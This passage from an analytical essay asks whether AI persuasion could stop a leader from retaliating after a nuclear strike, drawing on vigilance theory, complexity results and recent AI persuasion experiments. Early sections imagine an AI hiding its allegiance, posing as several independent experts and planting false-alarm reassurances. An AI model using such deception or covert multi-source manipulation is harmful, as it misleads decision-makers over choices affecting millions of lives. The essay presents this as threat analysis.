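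A leader who held fire would be taking an enormous risk on a belief, so conspiracy theories are a weak comparison. Bad investments are a better one, because the victims lose money when they are wrong. In an interview, Rob Wiblin asked Mercier about day trading, in which Wiblin said at least 90 per cent of people lose money, and about multilevel marketing schemes, in which only the first few per cent of recruits can expect a profit. Mercier attributed day trading to a taste for gambling, which requires no persuasion. He admitted having no figures on marketing schemes and suggested that many of the sellers might enjoy the work. This is a weak answer, since recruits often join because a friend has talked them into it. Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* of *Not Born Yesterday* accepts that people have exaggerated human gullibility, but is much more sceptical of the claim that vigilance makes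 deception rare and unsuccessful.

Even people with expert advice can sometimes be fooled. Bernard Madoff's investment fraud, which collapsed in 2008, cost his clients roughly $17 billion, and some of them were banks and charities with professional advisers. Governments at war have fooled each other too. In June 1944, British intelligence used double agents to convince the German high command that the Normandy landings were a diversion and that the main invasion would come near Calais. Germany kept strong forces there for weeks.

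Both deceptions worked because they passed the listeners' checks. Madoff's clients thought he was competent and on their side. The Germans thought the double agents were their own spies, and most German commanders already expected an invasion near Calais. An AI could do the same by hiding whom it worked for and telling a leader something he already half believed. During an apparent attack, for instance, it could have an apparently friendly source tell him it was a false alarm. This seems to be the most realistic way around epistemic vigilance, and it depends more on hiding the source well than on eloquence.

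Vigilance may also lapse within closed groups. In Cognition and Culture's *Epistemic vigilance… and epistemic recklessness*, the anthropologist Pascal Boyer describes a community of believers who do not welcome dissenters, and suggests that they have moved from vigilance to recklessness. A dictator's inner circle may have similar habits. Mercier mentions a North Korean official who announced that Kim Jong Un could teleport, and explains the claim as a display of loyalty so embarrassing that only a true loyalist would make it. Such officials might repeat almost anything Kim said, but that doesn't make them or him any more likely to believe a foreigner.

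### Defences that evolved against human speakers

People's vigilance against deception evolved for dealing with other people, often ones they knew, so AI companies might find ways around it. Food companies exploited appetite in a similar way: it evolved before foods like crisps existed, and it now leads many people to eat badly. Mercier answers that even most overweight people exceed their calorie needs by only about 10 per cent, so the mismatch between appetite and modern food is less dramatic than it sounds. He also agrees with Wiblin that people who find they can no longer tell true from false would mostly stop changing their minds. That would not help a nuclear attacker, because a leader who distrusts every message will probably do what he had already planned.

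Better lying might help an AI less than expected, because people are already bad at detecting lies. Sperber and colleagues cite studies in which trained observers struggled to spot liars from their behaviour, and others in which three-year-olds lied successfully. People protect themselves better by considering what a speaker knows and wants, and leaders could still consider what a nuclear attacker wants, however well the AI lied.

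An AI would have a clearer advantage in being able to pose as many people at once. Mercier says people consistently fail to notice when seemingly independent sources all got their information from the same place. A human deceiver needs accomplices to exploit this, but one AI could pose as a retired general, two academics and a junior diplomat who all reach the same reassuring conclusion. Intelligence services call this problem circular reporting and train analysts to look for it, though the analysts sometimes miss it.

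People might also have weaknesses that no human speaker has ever found. Evolution could select only against tricks that people tried, so a long record of resisting human persuaders cannot prove that people would resist every possible persuader. But to exploit such a weakness, an AI would have to find a trick that preachers, salesmen and interrogators did not discover in thousands of years.

### Why the right facts may be hard to find

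Mathematics offers a different reason for doubt. Suppose a persuader knows a number of true facts and can choose which ones to mention. Each fact rules out some of the possibilities the listener had in mind. After the listener hears a selection of facts, R, the probability they give to some claim, E, is

P(E | R) = P(E and R) / P(R)

where P(R) is the total probability of all the possibilities that R leaves open. The persuader wants a selection that raises this number to some threshold, such as 90 per cent.

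Choosing which facts to mention is difficult because facts can change each other's meaning. Imagine four equally likely possibilities, with the claim true in the first two and false in the others. One fact rules out the first and third, which leaves belief in the claim at 50 per cent. Another rules out the first and fourth, which also leaves it at 50 per cent. Together, they leave only the second, and the listener becomes certain that the claim is true. A persuader who tested the facts one at a time would have discarded both. Testing every combination soon becomes impossible, because 100 facts allow about 10^30 combinations.

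Wojtowicz (2024) argues in *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?* that selecting information to persuade someone is an NP-complete problem. Anyone can quickly check whether a proposed selection works, but nobody knows a method that quickly finds a working one in every case, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

*Complexity Results of Persuasion* (Grastien, 2025) corrects a mistake in Wojtowicz's original proof. Wojtowicz had used a threshold of complete certainty, and Grastien shows that this version of the problem is easy to solve. True facts can only rule out possibilities, so if any selection of facts produces certainty, mentioning every fact will too. For lower thresholds, Grastien proves that the problem is at least as hard as exact cover, a well-known puzzle in which the player must choose sets from a collection so that each item appears in exactly one chosen set.

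In Grastien's construction, each fact stands for one of the sets. For every item in that set, mentioning the fact rules out a fairly likely possibility that counts against the claim and a much less likely one that counts in its favour. The persuader has to rule out all the unfavourable possibilities and as few favourable ones as possible. Belief reaches the threshold only if the chosen sets cover every item without overlapping, so anyone who could always solve the persuader's problem quickly could also solve exact cover quickly.

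This seems to limit superhuman persuasion only loosely, because it concerns the hardest cases and many real cases are easy. As Wojtowicz notes, someone who wants an average to look high can report only the high measurements. The hard cases are also hard for human advocates, and a machine would get further with them. It might not get much further by brute force, since a computer 1,000 times faster could handle only about ten more facts, but shortcuts often do far better on problems like this.

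The result also supports the other side in one way, because a selection of facts that is very hard to find can be easy to follow once someone presents it. Wojtowicz uses this to explain why people are open to persuasion even when all the relevant information is public. So an AI might find a convincing case for restraint that a leader's own staff would never have thought of.

The bigger obstacles for an attacker are ones the mathematics assumes away. A real attacker would have to guess how a leader will react to each fact, whereas the persuader in the model knows. A suspicious leader would also wonder what the speaker has left out, which the listener in the model never does. And computing power is no use if no selection of true facts would make a state's promises look reliable, which may be the case when that state has just destroyed several of the leader's cities.

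### Whether great persuaders exist

Some sceptics doubt that even the most famous persuaders had the kind of extraordinary talent Scott Alexander assumes Bill Clinton has. Most famous politicians rose to power only once or twice, in one country, at a moment that suited them. If political persuasion were a skill like chess, one might expect some people to succeed repeatedly in very different settings, but it is hard to name any. Other supposed masters of persuasion are less impressive when examined closely. Hypnotists need willing subjects, and good salespeople, once they have learned the basics, depend mainly on finding the right customers and making many attempts.

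These sceptics also argue that skill helps more in some activities than in others. A careful child can always draw at tic-tac-toe, even against a superintelligence. Chess rewards far more skill, but it has fixed rules, clear results and almost no luck, whereas politics is full of accidents and opponents who adapt. Even the best political forecasters do better than others only over fairly short periods. The best possible persuader may likewise be not much better than the best humans.

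The shortage of repeat winners is weaker evidence than it seems, because hardly anyone gets a second attempt in a different setting. Lyndon Johnson probably had real persuasive talent, since chance alone doesn't explain his record. He dominated the Senate in the 1950s, and as president he helped push the Civil Rights Act of 1964 through Congress, largely by lobbying members one at a time.

Johnson was much less successful at persuading an enemy than at persuading senators. In April 1965 he proposed a billion-dollar development programme for Southeast Asia, which North Vietnam could join once there was peace, but Hanoi rejected it. He had spent years learning what each senator wanted and feared, and he could do them favours or make their lives difficult. He had no such history with Ho Chi Minh. An AI with good intelligence might come to know a foreign leader as well as Johnson knew the Senate,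 but the leader would not owe it favours as senators owed Johnson.

### Deterrence without the psychology

Some people expect nuclear deterrence to survive advanced AI for reasons that don't depend on whether leaders are hard to fool. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* lists several that concern equipment. States can keep their nuclear command systems physically separate from outside networks, so hackers cannot reach them. An attacker might send tiny drones to block the enemy's launch mechanisms, but the drones would probably miss some, which could leave dozens of warheads ready to fire. Winter-Levy and Lalwani instead base their argument on the attacker's uncertainty.

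The argument from uncertainty rebuts the case for persuasion even if Mercier is wrong and most people are quite easy to fool, because the attacker would still be betting that one particular leader could be fooled. The equipment argument doesn't rebut it, because persuasion doesn't require destroying the warheads.

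## What experiments on AI persuasion have measured

The case against superhuman persuasion relies almost entirely on the record of human persuaders, such as canvassers, propagandists and interrogators. Since 2023 researchers have also tested AI systems, mostly using the same procedure. A volunteer rates their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, chats by text with an AI instructed to change their mind, and then rates the statement again. A control group usually chats with an AI about something unrelated. If average agreement afterwards is ten points higher among people who chatted with the persuader than in the control group, the persuader had an effect of ten percentage points.

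An average effect of ten points could mean that everyone moved by ten, or that one person in ten swung from 0 to 100 and nobody else moved. The difference would matter a great deal to a government planning to rely on persuasion, because a president who goes from 95 to 85 per cent in favour of retaliating still retaliates. Some of the experiments also counted how many people changed sides, and those counts are a better guide to a launch decision than the averages.

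### From debates to elections

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, ran one of the early tests. They had 900 people debate online against either another person or GPT-4, a model from OpenAI. In some debates GPT-4 had a few personal details about its opponent, such as age, education and political affiliation. With those details, GPT-4 was more persuasive than human debaters in 64.4 per cent of the cases where the two differed in persuasiveness. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), which reviews the field, also gives this result as an 81.2 per cent rise in the odds of persuasion, since 64.4 per cent equals odds of 1.81 to one. Without the personal details, GPT-4's lead over people was small enough to be due to chance.

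Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) studied people who seemed much harder to persuade. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they believed in and their reasons for believing it, and GPT-4 then argued against those reasons over three rounds. Belief fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the drop lasted at least two months. But the participants most invested in a theory tended to resist, according to a close reading of the transcripts that Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) draw on in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*. Some decided that the chatbot was gullible, and one complained that it saw "everything as sunshine and rainbows" when the world was much darker.

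In 2025 researchers began comparing AI and human persuaders with money at stake. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) gave 888 people a quiz of ten questions, each with two possible answers, and paid them for correct answers. Their study, *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, first circulated with Philipp Schoenegger as lead author. Most quiz takers had a chat partner who tried to steer them towards a particular answer, sometimes the right one and sometimes the wrong one. The partner was either a person, who earned money for succeeding, or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Quiz takers chose the answer their partner wanted 67.5 per cent of the time with Claude and 59.9 per cent of the time with a person.

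The money did not protect quiz takers from bad advice. People who took the quiz alone got about 70 per cent of the answers right. That fell to 62 per cent when human partners argued for wrong answers, and to 55 per cent when Claude did. Claude's lead over human partners began at about 13 points and shrank by roughly one point with each further question, almost entirely on the questions where it was arguing for the wrong answer. After quiz takers had confidently seen through one of Claude's false arguments, they went along with it 60.5 per cent of the time, down from 72.6. Seeing through a human partner made no such difference. A second model, DeepSeek v3, did not do significantly better than people overall.

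Participants seem to have shown the vigilance that Hugo Mercier and his colleagues describe, but slowly. They followed a stranger's wrong answers often enough to lose money, then became warier as they gathered evidence about the stranger. A head of state would have such evidence about a nuclear attacker from the start.

Much larger experiments then tested what makes an AI persuasive. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults each talk with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. A conversation was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. This fits Mercier's view that people are easier to persuade when they can raise objections and get answers.

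Personal information mattered much less than the GPT-4 debates had suggested. Giving a model information about the person it was talking to added less than half a point on average, and no method of personalization added more than one point. This suggests that a psychological profile of an enemy leader might not help an attacker much. However, the models had only a participant's basic details and a short explanation of their opinion, and an intelligence service would know far more about a president.

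The researchers estimated that using ten times as much computing power to train a model would add only about 1.6 points to its persuasive effect. The final stages of training, in which a developer shapes how the model behaves, could matter more. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025, differed by 3.5 points although they were about the same size. The researchers also trained a separate model on some 56,000 conversations to predict which reply would change a person's mind the most, and had the persuader send the top-ranked of at least a dozen candidates. This added 2.3 points to freely available models, but only about 0.6 to the leading commercial ones. Developers can therefore score persuasiveness and select for it, which one commenter on *The Three AI Pills* had doubted.

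The researchers estimated that an AI built for maximum persuasion, using the most effective model, instructions and training, would shift opinions by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who disagreed at the start. These estimates apply to the models of early 2025. The shifts are large for political persuasion but cover less than half of the scale.

Hause Lin and colleagues tested the method during real election campaigns and published the results in *Nature* in December 2025. Before the 2024 American presidential election, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, and a model arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him, according to 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections*. The shift towards Harris was about four times the effect of video advertisements in earlier campaigns. In Canada and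 Poland, AIs moved opposition supporters by up to 10 points, as The Star reported in *Studies* (2025). David Rand, a senior author of the paper, said that roughly one in ten respondents in those two countries changed their answer about how they would vote that day.

Scientific American reported that the largest shift came among 500 people who discussed a Massachusetts ballot measure on legalising psychedelic drugs. Few voters probably had long-standing views on that subject, whereas by late 2024 most Americans had been forming opinions of Trump for most of a decade. Entrenched opinions are the most likely reason the AIs persuaded people least in the presidential race, although the experiments also differed in other ways.

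Joshua Kalla and David Broockman found that campaign contact has no average effect on how people vote. The effects in Lin's study may be larger partly because participants had already agreed to take part, whereas canvassers must first get people's attention. Lin's team also measured opinions straight after the conversation, which is when campaign contact had its clearest effects too.

### AI against expert persuaders

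*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the most demanding comparison between AI and human persuaders so far. The November 2026 version covers four experiments, in which persuaders held 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three experiments, participants discussed one of ten British policy proposals. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes and six exchanges, and nobody told participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

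The researchers tried hard to find persuasive humans and help them do well. Besides 132 ordinary members of the public, they recruited the winners of a three-week persuasion tournament, roughly the best tenth of 1,154 entrants. They also recruited 56 elite debaters, all at least semi-finalists in a major international competition and four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues everyone would argue about and were paid for about eight hours of research. Another group was made up of 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held around 10,000 canvassing conversations in their careers. The best-performing experts won prizes of up to £1,000.

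The AIs beat every group. They were models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, ranging from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and stronger models have come out since.

| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
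| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Forty-three of the debaters came back for eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, and saw what it would have written at any point in their own earlier conversations. They then wrote longer messages with more facts, but their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

The AIs also changed more people's minds. Among participants who began by opposing the proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent for the various human groups. This is the study's most striking result for the question of a leader's decision, but it has limits. A participant who moved from 45 to 55 on the scale would count as a convert, as would one who moved from 5 to 95. Some people also give a different answer the second time even if nobody has tried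 to persuade them. And participants gave up nothing by coming round to a policy proposal.

The results can also be compared with Scott Alexander's argument that an AI could be many standard deviations more persuasive than any human. The standard deviation among human persuaders of the same kind was only about 0.7 points, a rough estimate pooled across the groups because the elite debaters varied too little for a separate one. The AIs' lead of 4.6 points therefore puts them between six and seven standard deviations above the average elite debater, about as far as Alexander would put the most charismatic person alive above the average human. No human persuader in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as high as the AIs' average. The AIs were superhuman in the sense that they were better than the best people available, but their advantage was only a few points on a 100-point scale.

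Short text conversations between strangers may hide differences in talent that would show up in a long private meeting. The researchers acknowledge that experienced negotiators, salespeople or politicians might do better than the people they tested, and that face-to-face conversation could favour humans. But an enemy's AI would probably also be limited to text or voice calls, so the experiments are a reasonable match for what it could do.

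### Why the AIs won

The AIs' replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while an elite debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. To test whether this explained their lead, Hackenburg and colleagues made some of the AIs wait about as long as a debater before each reply and keep their messages about as short. These AIs' lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points and a margin of error of less than two points either way.

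The extra words seem to have contained facts, or at least statements that sounded like facts. An unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and a restricted one made about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of such claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in their persuasiveness. Slowing the AIs down also lowered participants' ratings of how strong the arguments were and how much they had learned by about 12 points each, but their sense that the other side understood them fell by only about seven.

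The larger British study of 2025 had pointed the same way. Hackenburg and colleagues tested eight sets of instructions based on different theories of persuasion. Telling the AI to supply facts and evidence worked best, while telling it to appeal to the listener's moral values worked worse than simply telling it to be persuasive.

These results do not prove that the claims themselves persuade people, because restricting the AIs changed the speed and length of their messages as well as the number of claims. If the claims do matter, each one might add a little, a long list might be more likely to include the one argument that appeals to a particular listener, or people might take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong. Quantity alone would probably not impress a president with a competent staff for long, but an AI that could make dozens of arguments in a few minutes might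 well produce one that the president found hard to answer.

Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and participants' sense that their partner was making things up was almost unrelated to how much their partner got wrong. This is evidence against the idea that people carefully check what they hear. Dan Sperber and his colleagues argue that people check carefully only when a mistake would hurt them. The results are weaker evidence against that view, because nobody in these conversations stood to lose anything by believing a false statistic about housing or taxes.

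These results give little support to the idea that AI will win by superhuman charm or by some method that humans cannot imagine. The AIs did something that good debaters already do, and did it faster. However, an AI held to human speed still matched some of the best debaters in the world, after those debaters had spent eight hours studying how it worked. The data do not show that AIs have reached the limit of what an argument of a given length can achieve.

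An attacker could benefit from the AI's speed only if the leader could keep up. Six replies of 294 words total more than 1,700 words, which most people need about seven minutes to read. A president with less than ten minutes to decide whether to launch before the warheads land would have time for little else. If the AI could send only a few short messages, it would lose the advantage that made it better than a human. It could regain that advantage in a confrontation that lasted weeks, or in the hours after a strike.

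### How quickly the effects fade

In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again, a median of ten months after their conversations. Among the 2,782 who rated the same policies again, the AIs' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Most of the loss may come early, because in the 2025 British study only 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month.

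The small effect that remained after ten months is evidence that some participants had really changed their minds. People who had only said what the researchers seemed to want to hear would have had little reason to keep saying it that long.

How much the fading matters depends on how long the persuasion has to last. After a strike, an AI would need to keep the leader persuaded for hours or days, because a leader who holds fire at first can still launch later. None of these studies measured how much of the effect survives over so short a period. If the persuasion happened in peacetime, a year before the crisis, these figures suggest that one conversation would have almost no effect by then, so the attacker would have to keep repeating it.

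### Listeners who have been warned

Unlike a leader hearing from a nuclear attacker, participants in many of these studies did not know that the other side wanted to change their minds. When people learn in advance that someone intends to persuade them, psychologists call it forewarning. Two studies from 2026 measured its effect on persuasion by AI.

*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans. In the first, GPT-4.1 argued with participants about housing policy, and in the second, Grok 4.5 argued with them about one of 15 political questions. Before the conversation, some participants read a few sentences explaining that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, and that people can instruct them to persuade or manipulate. Overall, this warning reduced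 the change in people's opinions by 48 per cent. Some participants in the second experiment also learned which side the AI would take, but this gave them no detectable extra protection.

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes a similar test on 60 British policy questions, chosen because AI had been especially persuasive on them before. Telling people that the chatbot intended to persuade them reduced its effect on all 60 questions, while a simpler label did little. The statistical method pulls the estimate for each question towards the average, so a reduction on all 60 is less remarkable than it sounds. Still, both studies found effects in the same direction.

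Forewarning weakens persuasion but doesn't stop it. In Orchinik and Rand's experiments, about half of the effect remained. The voters in Lin and colleagues' study also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia (2025) noted, but it still moved them by up to 10 points in Canada and Poland. A leader would have a much stronger warning than a few sentences of general advice, because they would know who had sent the AI and why, and might have just seen what its owners were willing to do.

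Warning people that the AI favours their opponents comes a little closer to that situation. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had ChatGPT try to correct 2,144 Americans who held an economic belief that most economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some participants first read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed. The strongest version of this warning included a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive with a leading politician from that party.

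Warning participants reduced the change in their beliefs by 28 per cent and had a larger effect on outright reversals. Among people who had held the mistaken belief strongly, 34 per cent abandoned it completely when they had read no warning, compared with 22 per cent after the strongest warning. The warned participants wrote more and argued back harder, rather than disengaging or simply dismissing what ChatGPT wrote. An attacker's AI might therefore get a real argument out of a hostile leader, if the leader agreed to talk at all, but the leader would be looking for objections.

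### Changing minds and prompting action

Nearly all of these studies measured opinions, but preventing nuclear retaliation would require changing what leaders do. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, tested whether AI could also change people's behavior. Across two experiments, 14,779 British adults talked to an AI about one of several political causes and then had the chance to sign a real petition with their name and email address. One petition called for action to stop the risk of nuclear war. In the second experiment, people who had talked to a persuasive AI were 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign than people in the control group.

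The researchers were surprised to find little relationship between changing people's opinions and changing their behaviour. They compared 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment and eight persuasion strategies in the second. In both experiments, the ones that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to change their opinions, but it was the worst of the eight strategies for getting them to sign. It increased signing by 16.2 percentage points, compared with 23.7 for a mixture of all the strategies. The techniques that increased signing most included having people make a concrete plan and leading them through a series of small commitments.

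The AIs changed opinions mostly among people who did not already support the cause, but the extra signatures they obtained came mostly from existing supporters.

In the fourth experiment in the comparison with experts, Hackenburg and colleagues gave each participant a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children, after talking to either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity over seven years. They increased the average donation by about 7 pence compared with the control group, and Claude increased it by about 21 pence. This gap is wider than any of the AIs' leads in changing opinions, so the AI advantage in persuasion carries over to at least one kind of action. About four and a half months later, when participants received another £1, neither Claude nor the canvassers had any detectable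 effect on donations.

Most people are willing to sign a petition or give away 21 pence if someone gives them a reason. The attacker, by contrast, has to stop a leader from doing something that the leader, the armed forces and perhaps most of the surviving public already want to do. If the petition results carry over to this case, an AI would have its best chance with a leader who privately thought retaliation was pointless and needed encouragement to act on that belief. The facts and arguments that are so effective at changing opinions might not be the best way to encourage such a leader.

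### How a head of state differs from the participants

A leader in a nuclear crisis would differ from a paid volunteer in prior commitment, knowledge, stakes, hostility towards the speaker and willingness to listen. The experiments offer some evidence about most of these differences, but only in mild forms.

Prior commitment would probably make a leader harder to persuade, but nobody has measured how much harder for someone who has staked a career and a country's safety on a position. In the British study of 2025, people who disagreed at the start moved further than average, by 15.2 points compared with 9.4 for everyone, and the AIs' lead over human experts was also larger among people who were less in favour of the proposal. But people who already agree have less room to move, which would produce some of this pattern by itself. Disagreement is also not the same as commitment, and AIs did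 badly where commitment was probably greatest, among supporters of American presidential candidates and the most devoted believers in conspiracy theories. Yet a third of the people with strong but mistaken beliefs about economics gave them up completely in three rounds of conversation. People can evidently give up a strong belief when the evidence is against it and it is not part of their loyalties, but a leader's promise to retaliate is much more like a loyalty.

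Knowledge slightly reduces the AIs' advantage over human persuaders. In the contest with experts, the AIs' lead was 7.0 points among participants who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. This makes sense if AIs persuade by supplying information, because well-informed people have already heard more of it. Leaders of nuclear states have presumably heard the general arguments against retaliation, but they might know very little about what had just exploded, who had launched it and whether more was coming. An AI could make many claims about those points that the leaders couldn't quickly check.

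These experiments don't establish whether higher stakes make AI persuasion more or less effective. Quiz takers in Liu and colleagues' study followed bad advice fairly often even though they lost money by doing so, so a small financial interest in the truth is not much of a defence. The petitions took people a few minutes, and the donations were less than a pound. Both of the 2026 studies that measured real behaviour list higher stakes as a subject for future research. Even considerably larger payments would be nowhere near the stakes of a decision about millions of lives, and there is no good reason to assume that a trend between £1 and £100 would continue that far.

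In the one experiment that gave participants a reason to be hostile, ChatGPT's supposed bias against their party reduced its persuasive effect by about a quarter. Partisan hostility is much milder than what a leader would feel toward a nuclear attacker. A foreign origin alone may not matter. *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants read that a new model came from either an American or a Chinese company before it argued with them about a social issue. Its supposed nationality made no difference to how persuasive it was. But neither country had any obvious interest in what those participants concluded, whereas a nuclear attacker would have an overwhelming interest in what the leader concludes.

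Participants differ from a head of state most in their willingness to listen. All of them had agreed to take part and were paid for it. In the 2025 British study, people could stop after two exchanges without losing their fee, but on average they went on for seven. Getting people to start a conversation is harder than keeping them in it. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked 3,600 people in the United States and Britain how interested they would be in hearing from a campaign that disagreed with them on an issue they cared about. Average interest was slightly below the middle of a seven-point scale. It was about 0.2 points lower when the campaign openly aimed to persuade them, although only the British difference was statistically significant. People considered it less acceptable for a campaign to use a chatbot than a human, but they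 were no less willing to take part when it did.

People's reluctance to talk seems to depend more on what the speaker wants than on whether the speaker is a machine. The persuasion experiments cannot show how many leaders would agree to talk to an attacker's AI, because they begin after participants have agreed to talk. However persuasive the AI was, it would have no effect on a leader who refused to talk to it.

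## Whether a persuader could reach the leader

Governments have several ways to get a message to an enemy's leader, but the enemy's officials control the receiving end of nearly all of them. They decide whether to answer, who translates, and what the leader sees. An AI with an excellent argument would need those officials to pass it on, or need a way around them.

The Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962 is a useful test because the American and Soviet governments tried almost every channel then available and recorded when messages arrived. The crisis began when the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba and blockaded the island.

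### Letters, broadcasts and envoys in 1962

On 26 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, sent President Kennedy a letter of around 3,000 words. It reached the American embassy in Moscow at 9:43 a.m. Washington time. The embassy had to translate and cable it, and the White House received it more than 11 hours later, according to CFR's *TWE Remembers*. Khrushchev could make a long argument by letter, and Kennedy could read all of it in translation, but Kennedy could not raise an objection and get an answer the same day.

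Khrushchev spent much of the letter arguing that the missiles were defensive, but he did not expect to succeed. "It is apparent that I will not be able to convince you," he wrote, according to the embassy's translation in *Department of State Telegram Transmitting Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy* (1962). He also doubted that more secret letters would add much. Kennedy's advisers took hope from an offer in the letter, which was closer to trade than to persuasion. If the United States promised not to invade Cuba, Soviet military specialists would no longer need to be there.

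The next day the Soviet leadership, wanting to move faster, broadcast a new letter on Moscow radio instead of waiting for translators and telegraph clerks, as JFK: The Last Speech's *Cuban Missile Crisis* recounts. A public broadcast can reach an enemy government within minutes, and no official there can refuse delivery. But the leader will usually get it as a translated summary and can reply only with another public statement. Kennedy replied this way on 28 October, answering a broadcast from Khrushchev before the official text had arrived. Public messages also make it harder to give way. The letter of 27 October demanded that the United States remove its missiles from Turkey, and Kennedy was willing to remove them but unwilling to announce it.

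He conveyed this through his brother Robert, the attorney general, who met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, alone that night. *Dobrynin's Cable to the Soviet Foreign Ministry* (1962) sets out the terms. The Soviet Union would stop work on the bases and make the missiles unusable under international control. The United States would lift the blockade, promise not to invade, and quietly withdraw the missiles from Turkey within four or five months. Robert Kennedy asked for an answer the next day and did not want a "wordy discussion". When the two men disagreed about American flights over Cuba, he said they were unlikely to convince each other and moved on.

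An ambassador can have a long, frank conversation, but his leader gets only his account of it. Khrushchev learned what Robert Kennedy had said from Dobrynin's telegram, which a Western Union messenger first carried by bicycle, according to AwesomeStories' *The Secret Deal*.

Mediators from other countries can sometimes get a hearing when an enemy can't. During the Cuban missile crisis, U Thant, the acting head of the United Nations, proposed that Moscow pause its arms shipments while Washington paused its blockade, and Khrushchev accepted. *Nuclear Hotlines* (Miller 2020) recounts that in 2002, when India and Pakistan seemed close to war, American diplomats thought the two sides needed the United States to give them a way out. But a mediator chooses what to pass on, so an attacker's AI would have to persuade the mediator first, and few mediators would want to help a state that had just used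 nuclear weapons keep what it had gained.

Kennedy's advisers also misunderstood the source of a message. On 26 October Alexander Fomin, the KGB's chief officer in Washington, took the television reporter John Scali to lunch and suggested that Moscow might remove the missiles if Kennedy promised not to invade. Scali's note reached the president that afternoon, and by evening Scali had taken Fomin an encouraging reply from "the highest officials". Fomin had acted on his own initiative, as CFR explains, but when Khrushchev's letter arrived, Kennedy and his advisers thought the two offers were coordinated.

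Fomin's lunch with Scali is an encouraging precedent for a persuader that hides its source, because a man without authority affected how a president read a letter from his main enemy. But Fomin had a real post at the Soviet embassy, and the White House badly wanted to hear what he said.

These channels would have given an AI little chance to use its advantage in speed and volume of facts. A letter could hold enough text, since Khrushchev's was longer than everything an AI typically writes in one of the persuasion experiments, but the channels didn't allow a conversation. From 26 to 28 October, Khrushchev sent Kennedy three public or secret letters and Kennedy sent two back, fewer exchanges than a volunteer has with a chatbot in a quarter of an hour.

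### The hotline

The delays frightened both governments into setting up a direct link. The *Memorandum of Understanding* (FAS, 1963) made each government responsible for its own end and for promptly delivering messages to its leader. Washington would write in English and Moscow in Russian. The link originally used teleprinters, and never a red telephone. The designers chose text so that the leaders could read carefully before answering, instead of relying on rapid interpretation during a phone call, according to the Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements*. Since 2008 the hotline has carried messages by secure email.

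The Moscow–Washington hotline's busiest known period was the Six-Day War of June 1967, when Israel fought Egypt, Syria and Jordan. The two superpowers backed opposite sides and exchanged about 20 messages. The State Department's *Six Days of War, June 5–10, 1967* gives the times of the messages from the war's last morning, when Premier Alexei Kosygin and President Johnson sent three each in a little over three hours. Kosygin's messages took 12 to 21 minutes to get from the Soviet machine to Johnson, including a quick translation. Johnson then took 25, 45 and 11 minutes to approve his replies.

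At that rate, the six exchanges of a typical AI persuasion experiment would take more than six hours. Faster equipment would help only a little, because Johnson's deliberations took longer than sending and translating the messages, and an AI in Moscow could not have hurried him. A rushed translation might also lose a good deal of a carefully worded argument. Two days earlier, Johnson had first received one of Kosygin's messages as an on-the-spot translation, and the official version came two hours later, according to the Jewish Virtual Library's *Lyndon Johnson Administration*.

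Reaching Johnson directly also did not make him more agreeable. On 10 June Kosygin warned that Soviet military action might bring the two countries "into a clash, which will lead to a grave catastrophe". Miller recounts that Johnson responded by sending the Sixth Fleet closer to Syria. The crisis passed, partly because Israel had by then taken the territory it wanted.

Some pairs of nuclear enemies lack a line like this. India and Pakistan have hotlines between their foreign ministries and between their directors of military operations, but the Arms Control Association found none between their nuclear command authorities. Moscow and Washington still have theirs, and Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said in June 2026 that it was working (Life.ru, 2026).

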